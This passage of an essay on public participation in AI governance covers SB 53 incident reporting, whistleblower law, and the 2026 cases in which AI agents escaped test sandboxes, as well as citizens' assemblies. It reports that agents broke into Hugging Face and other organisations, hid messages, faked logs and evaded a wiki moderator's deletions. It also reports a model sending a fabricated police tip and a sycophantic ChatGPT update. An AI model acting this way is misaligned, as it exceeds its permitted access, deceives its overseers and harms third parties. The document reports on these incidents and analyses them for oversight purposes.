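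AI's effect on the election as a whole is harder to judge. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats to win Congress, and reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Candidates who had made data centres central to their campaigns won a Senate seat in Ohio and the governorship of Texas. But petrol was expensive, the war with Iran was unpopular, and only 21% of Americans thought the economy was in good shape, so Democrats would probably have done well even without anger over data centres. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres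 alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The votes were about electricity bills, water and noise at least as much as AI. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless", and asked why anyone needed more of them when Netflix already worked. Dewey would have trusted residents to judge the local effects, since they know what it is like to live next to a data centre. But blocking construction is a very indirect way to control superintelligence. A company that can't build in one Ohio county can try the next, or go abroad, and the Cato Institute points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough places refused, AI development might slow for lack of computers, but it could also move to countries where American voters have no say.

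The public also got little from the federal government in the years before the election. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Trump rolled back federal safety rules at a time when most Americans wanted AI to slow down. Whatever voters intended in November, their votes can't have changed federal law yet, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January. The Cato Institute expects Congress and the White House to reach a stalemate on broad regulation, but thinks they are more likely to agree on narrower matters such as privacy, surveillance and children's use of chatbots. It expects the states to do more, and state legislators have introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions.

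Congress can more easily address children's use of chatbots because lawmakers can point to harm that has already happened and to angry parents. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, argued at the *Newsweek* webinar that there wasn't time to go through AI's dangers one by one. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate systems before companies release them. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for a threat to human existence. He suggested testing systems before their release and making sure someone reports when they go wrong.

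## Whether citizens can usefully report dangerous AI developments

Persily wanted someone to report when AI goes wrong, but people can report only what they can see. Chatbot users see how a released product behaves. People who live beside a data centre see the building, and the firm that sold its transformers sees the order. Only people inside an AI company see its unreleased models and the tests it runs on them.

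### What users and neighbours notice

Users have caught at least one serious fault that a company's own tests missed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Within days, users posted screenshots of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone on giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

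OpenAI later explained that a few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it released the update because the formal tests looked good and people in a trial liked it. The company had also trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that praise them. Those ratings probably helped cause the problem that users' complaints exposed. A complaint that describes what a chatbot did can be more useful than many ratings.

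This fault was easy to find because it turned up in so many conversations, but rarer faults take more searching. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study of conversations that people had posted on X. It found nearly 700 cases in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or ignore instructions. The people who posted them didn't have to file a report or know what a regulator might want, because the researchers did the sorting. The study helps show what kinds of misbehaviour exist, but it can't show how common they are, since people post what is strange or funny and a screenshot is easy to fake.

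Neighbours and suppliers can see how big an AI project is, but not what it is for. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where xAI had applied for a permit to run 15. The photographs were good evidence about air pollution but didn't show what xAI was training there. Residents could take them to the county health department, and a chip dealer who suspects smuggling can tell the US Commerce Department. Hibbard's informers would have been more useful because they would have worked on the project itself.

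### A form for catastrophes

California has the most direct American channel for public reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from AI developers and members of the public. The reporting portal is open and linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

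Four kinds of incident qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
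- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Members of the public are badly placed to report any of these. The first three require that someone has already been harmed, and the fourth happens inside the developer's systems. The flattering version of ChatGPT would have qualified only if it had contributed to a catastrophe.

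The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The office can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so the summary would not reveal whether it had left every report from the public unread.

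Giving priority to developers' reports is sensible if the office has few staff, because developers know far more than the public. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how to sort incoming reports, among other choices, and the early choices will shape the system for years. SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a way to contact it. For most users that is the more practical route, although the company then decides what happens to the complaint.

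In the European Union, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if no one has been harmed. But a chatbot can behave alarmingly without its maker breaking any rule, and the complaint has to allege a breach. The Act also lets businesses that build on general-purpose models complain about them to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't give the public that right.

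The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, is much easier to report to. Anyone can submit a published account, and editors decide whether to add it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) counted more than 2,000 reports there but noted that they covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. The database now covers a slightly wider range of cases. Its *DSEWiki* page lists, as Incident 1668, a 2026 case in which AI agents took over a German website for programmers.

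The same case shows why a person should check incident records written by AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write up incidents from the news. The events began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), a second record of the same events, dates their start to May 2023. Anyone counting incidents by year from these records would find one in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2026.

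### What employees may say, and to whom

An engineer at an AI company may see a danger months before anyone outside, but she also has the most to lose by reporting it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague who can deal with the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

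These protections are strong, but few people get them. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Contractors probably don't qualify, nor does an engineer who maintains the computers and happens to find something alarming. California's older whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports what she reasonably believes to be a crime or other breach of the law, but she may have no protection if what she found is alarming but legal.

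European law is broader. The AI Office opened an anonymous, encrypted reporting tool in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act. Those rules protect contractors, former staff and suppliers' employees as well as current employees, and can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act. But they probably would not save the job of an engineer in San Francisco. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and contractors throughout the United States.

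### Who found the runaway agents

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into systems their developers had not meant them to enter. These incidents are the best test so far of who notices when this happens.

| Where the agents went | Began | Who noticed | Who linked it to an AI company | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Its own security team | OpenAI | 16–21 July |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's Claude | April | Anthropic | Anthropic | 30 July |
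| DseWiki, a German site | May | The site's moderator, who took it for spam | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | 4 September |
| Wikimedia sites, including Wikidata | By May | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | 5 October |

Nobody made these discoveries by chatting with a released product. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had stopped an intrusion involving more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says its security team spotted the unusual activity internally, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its models.

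That announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If organisations can miss an intruder in their own systems for weeks or months, it would be unreasonable to expect the public to be better at noticing such incidents.

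The German case is more encouraging. According to Business Today (2026), DseWiki's moderator noticed strange posts on 2 June and spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting them by hand. The agents worked out that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names starting with "ZZZ". The moderator saw this evidence but reasonably thought it was spam.

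In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents and recognised their work in what the moderator had been deleting. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report, describes the clues. The edits came at superhuman speed, about half the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs pointed to data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. Recognising much of this required no deep theory. It helped that the researchers knew agents might do such a thing, but a moderator could learn that in five minutes.

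Volunteers then took up the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. His group, Swarmchasers, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents. The agents had permission to use the web (Fortune, 2026), so there was no security breach to reveal their activity.

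Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation, though OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged it. If any of these sources were employees, they took a considerable risk, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

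### Why the law produced no report

SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The law excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's explanation that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that this was deception outside such a test, although it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If lawyers can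 disagree about whether such a dramatic case counts, a member of the public filling in the form is unlikely to know.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked for a duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that, after the German case became public, OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the rules, but a company can tell a website that its agents have taken it over even without a standard.

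Outside investigators also depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

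### Fifty warnings among a hundred thousand

If California invited everyone to report anything worrying, false reports could far outnumber true ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have 100 million chatbot sessions and 100 of them are dangerous. If users report half of the dangerous sessions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, officials receive 50 true reports and about 100,000 false ones. An official who opens one at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a real danger.

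Now a second person checks every report, independently and with the same error rates. Half of the 50 true reports survive, which leaves 25. So do 0.1% of the false ones, which leaves about 100. One in five of the remaining reports is now real. The improvement is so large because each check multiplies the odds:

odds after a check = odds before × (share of dangerous sessions flagged / share of harmless sessions flagged)

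The fraction is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500. The odds that a session is dangerous start at 1 to a million, rise to 1 to 2,000 after the user's report, and reach 1 to 4 after the second check.

Public education can help or hurt, depending on what it teaches. If a campaign gets users to report all 100 dangerous sessions without raising more false alarms, the chance that a given report describes a real danger rises only to 1 in 1,000. If it instead teaches them what isn't worth reporting, and false alarms fall to a tenth, the chance is 1 in 200, even though users find no more real dangers. A campaign that only frightens people could triple the false alarms and lower the chance to 1 in 6,000. Advice on what not to report, and on saving the whole conversation, would therefore do more good than a general appeal for vigilance.

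Adding reviewers is the cheaper improvement. At five minutes a report, checking all 100,050 would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five people working for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. But the reviewers would throw away 25 real warnings, which is a lot if any one of them could have prevented a disaster. It might be better to train them to be less strict. If they kept 90% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones, 45 real warnings would remain among about 1,000 false ones, and a specialist could check them all in a few weeks.

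The arithmetic depends on the second check being independent. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a villain's speech about destroying humanity, and his brother photographs the answer and reports it. A reviewer who sees only the photograph may make the same mistake as the brother, in which case the second check adds as little as Goldman's follower who copies a guru. The reviewer needs the full record of the conversation, which the company has and the state usually doesn't. To check reports properly, a public office would need the power to demand records.

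The example also treats every danger as a single event. But the flattering version of ChatGPT misbehaved in many conversations at once, so similar complaints arrived together. A reviewer can spot this pattern without judging each complaint separately. Rumours also produce clusters of complaints, for example when a popular video tells people to ask a chatbot whether it is conscious.

American aviation has had a comparable system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, where at least two analysts read each one. People who promptly report an unintentional breach can usually avoid a penalty. Most of the reporters are professionals who know what a near miss looks like, so this is better evidence for collecting reports from AI engineers than from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose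 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among the main design choices who reports, whether they can stay anonymous, what happens after a report, and whether a system collects only actual harms or near misses as well. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, whereas the aviation system also collects near misses.

### Suspicion and the burden of watching

False alarms also hurt the people accused. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators on Reddit wrongly linked a missing student to the attack, and strangers sent his family abusive messages. Similar mistakes would be easy to make about AI research, because some safety researchers train models to deceive people so that they can study how deception works. A cleaner or junior colleague who saw only a whiteboard might report a researcher who was trying to prevent a disaster.

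Asking neighbours to watch one another also has a bad history. In 2002 the US Justice Department planned Operation TIPS, which would have asked workers such as utility staff and truck drivers to report suspicious activity. Many people objected to turning workers who visit homes into informers, and Congress banned the programme that year. If people were asked to report suspicious computer purchases, they would probably report many students, gamers and small businesses.

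Much of this objection no longer applies if the public reports what a system did rather than whom they suspect. The chatbot's words, the date and the product's name are enough to start with, and trained staff can find out who was responsible. Keeping reports confidential protects innocent people from a mob, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether officials ignored a warning. The yearly summary ought therefore to include how many public reports the office received and how many it read.

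AI systems can file false reports too. A sceptical newsletter, AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, reports that in July an Anthropic model under automated testing sent an invented tip about a murder to a website for unsolved cases in Philadelphia. A spam filter caught it, and police said that a person would have reviewed it anyway. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. One faulty agent could send far more false tips than the 100,000 in the example, which is a good reason to build the filter before advertising the reporting form.

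AI Central also argues that people who have never run an AI agent can't tell a catastrophe from an ordinary software bug. That is sometimes true, but the German moderator's mistake was to worry too little. Someone who doesn't know what agents do may stay calm when there is good reason to complain.

The most troubling objection to public reporting is that it could let companies leave monitoring to everyone else. After the other cases came out, Wikimedia had to do its own investigation. It found millions of requests from OpenAI's agents, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May, and a few edits that seemed intended to misuse a citation tool. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, complaining that the burden "is falling onto everyone else",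 including small organisations. She wanted AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

A label giving the company's name and an address for complaints would help a volunteer moderator more than any lesson about superintelligence. If the edits on 2 June had carried such a label, the moderator could have written to OpenAI that evening. An agent trying to avoid detection might remove the label, as some of those on DseWiki might have done, so the company would have to attach it somewhere the agent can't change it.

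## What citizens conclude when they are briefed and given time

Anyone can answer a pollster's question in seconds or report a misbehaving chatbot in a few minutes. A mini-public, whose members the organisers choose by lot, takes days. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, trace the idea of decisions by random citizens back to ancient Athens. Its best-known modern examples include Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion. There have been more than 1,000 such processes worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*

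A mini-public also weakens the case for rational ignorance. One voter among 300 million has almost no effect on AI policy, but one member among 40 can change a recommendation, so she has a reason to pay attention.

### How a mini-public works

The organisers first write to people chosen at random. If they advertised for volunteers, campaigners and lobbyists would be the first to apply. Most people ignore the letter or can't spare the time, so the organisers hold a second draw among those who agree to come. They weight this draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics. Otherwise it would probably contain too many graduates.

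The members then receive a briefing, because most know little about the subject and each has seen different news. Any briefing can be one-sided, so the members also question experts who disagree. A member still faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts when she can't check what they say. But she can ask one expert to respond to the other on the spot, and ask again if the response misses the point.

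The members then talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator. This helps people who would never speak in front of forty strangers, and it keeps confident talkers from taking all the time. Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. To draft a recommendation, they have to write down who must do what, which is harder than agreeing that AI should be "safe", and the vote shows how many members object.

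The Deliberative Poll, a variant that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses, measures whether people change their minds. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions, and so does a control group that doesn't deliberate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) then compares the changes in the two groups:

effect of deliberating = change among participants − change in the control group

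Suppose support for an AI treaty rises from 50% to 65% among participants, while alarming news raises it from 50% to 60% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 5 of the 15 points, but without a control group, researchers would have attributed all 15 to it.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers sent a questionnaire and an invitation to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers chose 40 of them by weighted draw.

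| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The draw corrected the surplus of graduates but only part of the shortage of people on the right, and it couldn't make up for the 90% who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they didn't know enough about AI, so the assembly may have missed many of the people whose understanding is most in doubt.

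The members chose their own agenda. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center, explained how AI works and what it takes to build, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security. After more expert hearings on the second day, small groups proposed issues, and the members narrowed these to eight clusters through a preference vote and further discussion. On the third day they merged some clusters, dropped one as a separate topic and kept five. They spent the last day writing proposals, correcting the wording together on a large screen and voting where they had to choose between versions. The organisers gave no vote counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a proposal had the support of all 40 members or only 21.

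The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI companies and users, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of them concerns superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. The members came closest in their preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

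Yet in the survey beforehand, 63% of Swiss respondents were already very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI when asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Almost as many chose this as chose ethics and transparency, though far more, 68%, chose data protection.

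The members may have felt that Switzerland could do little about a superintelligence in California. The briefing may also have steered them towards other subjects, since the published programme lists open models, data security and Swiss AI projects but not extinction. People who set their own agenda tend to choose what they have just heard about and what their government can change. Organisers who want an assembly to consider extinction probably have to start with a question about it.

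One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples of where the money could go. It is awkward that the members suggested funding the university that had briefed them about AI, though they may simply have agreed with their neighbours, since 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. In an exit survey, 39 members gave EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. They could judge whether Salathé had treated them fairly, but they could not know what another expert would have told them.

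On average, the members said they had become more favourable to AI. The change was statistically significant, but without a control group it's impossible to know how much of it came from the four days.

### Participants nobody drew by lot

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They recommended, among other things, that private companies have to show a public benefit before using Scottish health data, and that new commercial data centres set up trusts to share their gains with people living nearby.

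People who run hospitals know things about patient records that 99 randomly chosen Scots would take weeks to learn, so consulting them was a reasonable way to get practical advice. But the organisers can't infer from that advice what Scots in general would want. The participants seem to have recognised this limitation, because one of their main recommendations was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with members chosen by lot. They also asked for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts.

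The peace group Project Save the World ran a five-week inquiry into AI from late October 2025. Its recruitment was less like a lottery, since the fifteen participants paid to join, but it dealt much more directly with the singularity. Eight people took part in the final session, which Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints. They discussed whether an AI might resist being switched off because it couldn't otherwise finish its task, and whether development should pause. A Russian interpreter thought even a 2% or 5% risk to humanity would be unacceptable. A former energy executive said a pause would only help "the bad guys", and an Australian scientist suggested detecting large data centres from space by their heat.

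These are good contributions, and they suggest that people without technical training can discuss loss of control after a few weeks of reading. But these people had paid to spend five weeks on the risks of AI, so we can infer almost nothing about anyone else's views from their agreement that AI is a serious threat. The moderator, Metta Spencer, also set the questions and explained the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Near the end she proposed her own idea for a global citizens' assembly on AI, though she admitted that a moderator shouldn't do this, and one participant after another supported it.

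It appears in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026). The document says that pausing development until AI's basic design is safer would be ideal but is unrealistic. It presents the recommendations as a consensus, although in the final session at least two participants had argued for a pause. A secret vote would have shown whether they had changed their minds or given up arguing.

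### Giving thousands of people both sides

A cheaper method gives people the briefing and the opposing arguments without a meeting. In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024) asked 3,610 registered voters to take the role of a policymaker in an online exercise. They read a briefing, judged the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and then gave their own recommendation. Experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the text, and the researchers used a readability test to check that someone with a high-school education could follow it.

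The last part of the exercise dealt with loss of control. The briefing said that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others find this unrealistic. It added that in one survey, more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. The proposed international treaty included rules to ensure that people could always shut down large AI systems and an agency to inspect those systems. Most respondents found the arguments on both sides convincing, yet 77% supported the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

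This is probably the best evidence of what Americans think about controlling advanced AI after hearing both sides. Its one large gap is that the researchers asked for opinions only after the briefing, so they can't show whether it changed anybody's mind.

In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, which had no briefing, Republicans and Democrats were 34 points apart in their support for a federal agency for AI. After the Maryland briefing, the gap was 13 points, with 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats in favour. The smaller gap may not be due to hearing the arguments, because the questions differed and ChatGPT had become famous in the year between the two surveys.

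Briefed citizens' views on other AI policies have been fairly steady. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,202 adults. Support for requiring AI to pass a government test before it makes decisions about loans, jobs or health care was 79%, compared with 81% in 2024. Support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%. The announcement gives no new figure for the treaty on large-scale AI.

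Respondents in these surveys couldn't ask an expert questions or hear other people's objections, and they could click "favour" without understanding the briefing.

### When an AI company asks

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online tool, and could add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because in trials without this filter participants were confused and went off topic. A proper briefing might have allowed the organisers to include these people.

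Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept the statements that did well in both. Each statement's score was

share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and it needed about 0.723 to get in. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses. Multiplying also protects the smaller group. Before the organisers cleaned the data, the groups had 708 and 386 people. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one liked a statement, it would have 82% support overall but a score of only 0.5.

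This is a sensible way to find rules that few people object to, but it can't settle a divisive question. In Politico's 2026 poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development. If those were the two groups, a pause would score about 0.26. Participants had little chance to demand a pause anyway, because the organisers asked for rules for a chatbot and removed statements they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible.

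Anthropic trained one small test model on the public's rules and another on its own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two did equally well at language and mathematics, and that the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its actual product. This is the one known change to result from the work of a thousand people. In January 2026 the company replaced those rules with a new constitution that relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on specific rules, according to Fortune (2026).

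In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers, and the company compared their rankings with its own rules. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested and deferred or rejected others. The participants worked alone and judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, so the exercise was closer to market research than to a mini-public.

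*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project funded by OpenAI, shows how much the choice of participants can matter. Anyone could join, and about half of the international group worked in or around AI. The group agreed that the world needed a permanent forum on AI regulation but opposed a global AI agency. A few months later, 77% of the Maryland respondents wanted an international agency to inspect AI projects. The wording explains some of the difference, since the *Recursive Public* statements mentioned world government. People who work in AI may also like inspections less because they would have to submit to them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that their project had no decision-maker to receive its results, unlike the Taiwanese consultations on which they modelled it.

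### A deliberation on superintelligence

No mini-public in 2025 or 2026 seems to have debated superintelligence and had its members' opinions measured before and after, though several have come close to the subject. In October 2025, 254 people took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which had control groups, but they discussed software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment.

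The following month, 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents in a forum that Stanford organised with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to give agents low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial ones if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. That safeguard works only if the agent asks, and eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without asking for approval. Participants' views may have changed since then.

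It is hard to predict whether deliberating on superintelligence would make people more or less worried about it. The Swiss members became more favourable to AI after two weekends at a university that builds it, while the Harvard audience became more worried after an evening with Nate Soares. Both groups may have moved towards the views of the people who briefed them.

### Who writes the briefing

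Organisers can steer a mini-public without lying, by choosing the experts, leaving information out, or asking a question that takes the main issue for granted. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Civil-society groups and academics had checked the briefing materials for balance, but even a balanced answer to those questions wouldn't show whether people wanted companies to build the agents at all.

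Using reviewers from opposing camps, as Maryland did, and letting members call extra witnesses both help balance a briefing, but people disagree about what balance would mean for superintelligence. Some researchers would think it fair to give Yudkowsky and LeCun an hour each, while others would think this gave one of them too much credit. A better check would be to hold two assemblies on the same question, one briefed by people who fear superintelligence and the other by people who don't, with experts from each side answering questions at both. If the assemblies reached similar conclusions, the briefings probably hadn't decided the result. Otherwise, the public would at least know not to rely on either assembly.

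### Who pays, and who listens

Good assemblies are expensive. The French climate convention cost more than €5 million, although that is less than ten cents per person in France. The political fund Leading the Future started with enough money to pay for over a dozen such conventions. A waitress invited to an assembly will care more about losing two weekends of wages and tips, and she will probably decline unless the organisers compensate her.

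Software can reduce the cost of deliberation. The forum on AI agents met on an AI-assisted online platform, and Devine and colleagues used language models to group and summarise hundreds of statements. But Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions can't yet govern this kind of deliberation properly. A summary that leaves out an objection does the same damage as a biased briefing, and the omission looks worse if the company under discussion made the software. The Swiss members were proud to have deliberated without AI.

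Spending the money makes little sense if nobody acts on the result. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals without filtering them, then dropped or weakened many. In 2021 the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Ireland's government did act when its assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion. It held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters approved the change. The Irish process had a clear question and a vote at the end, whereas the organisers describe the Swiss proposals on AI as "a working basis".

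Official bodies often promise to listen to the public, but it is hard to check whether they do. The chair of a British commission on AI in health care said that evidence from the public, some of it from deliberative sessions, would directly influence its recommendations. MHRA (2026) published the findings in June.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens a say in which companies can win some federal contracts. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions, the documents that set out an AI model's values. To win a contract with this requirement, a company would have to train its models on one of the three. No company would have to comply, but Frazier expects few to turn down the money.

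This would make the citizens much harder to ignore, but it would also give a lot of power to whoever drafts the options. The council would choose from constitutions written by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures, and a government centre would help prepare the training. The plan covers how AI behaves, not whether anyone should build a superintelligence. A government could make that decision the same way, for example by refusing contracts to any company that went ahead before an assembly agreed. An assembly would also be a more informative test of "strong public buy-in" than a poll.

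### Beyond one country, and in time

A Swiss assembly can't stop an American company or accept a risk of extinction on behalf of other countries. But its members can refuse the risk for themselves and tell their government to seek a treaty. A refusal doesn't expose anyone else to the danger, so a national assembly has a much better claim to refuse the risk than to accept it. People elsewhere might still object that the refusal delayed a cure they needed.

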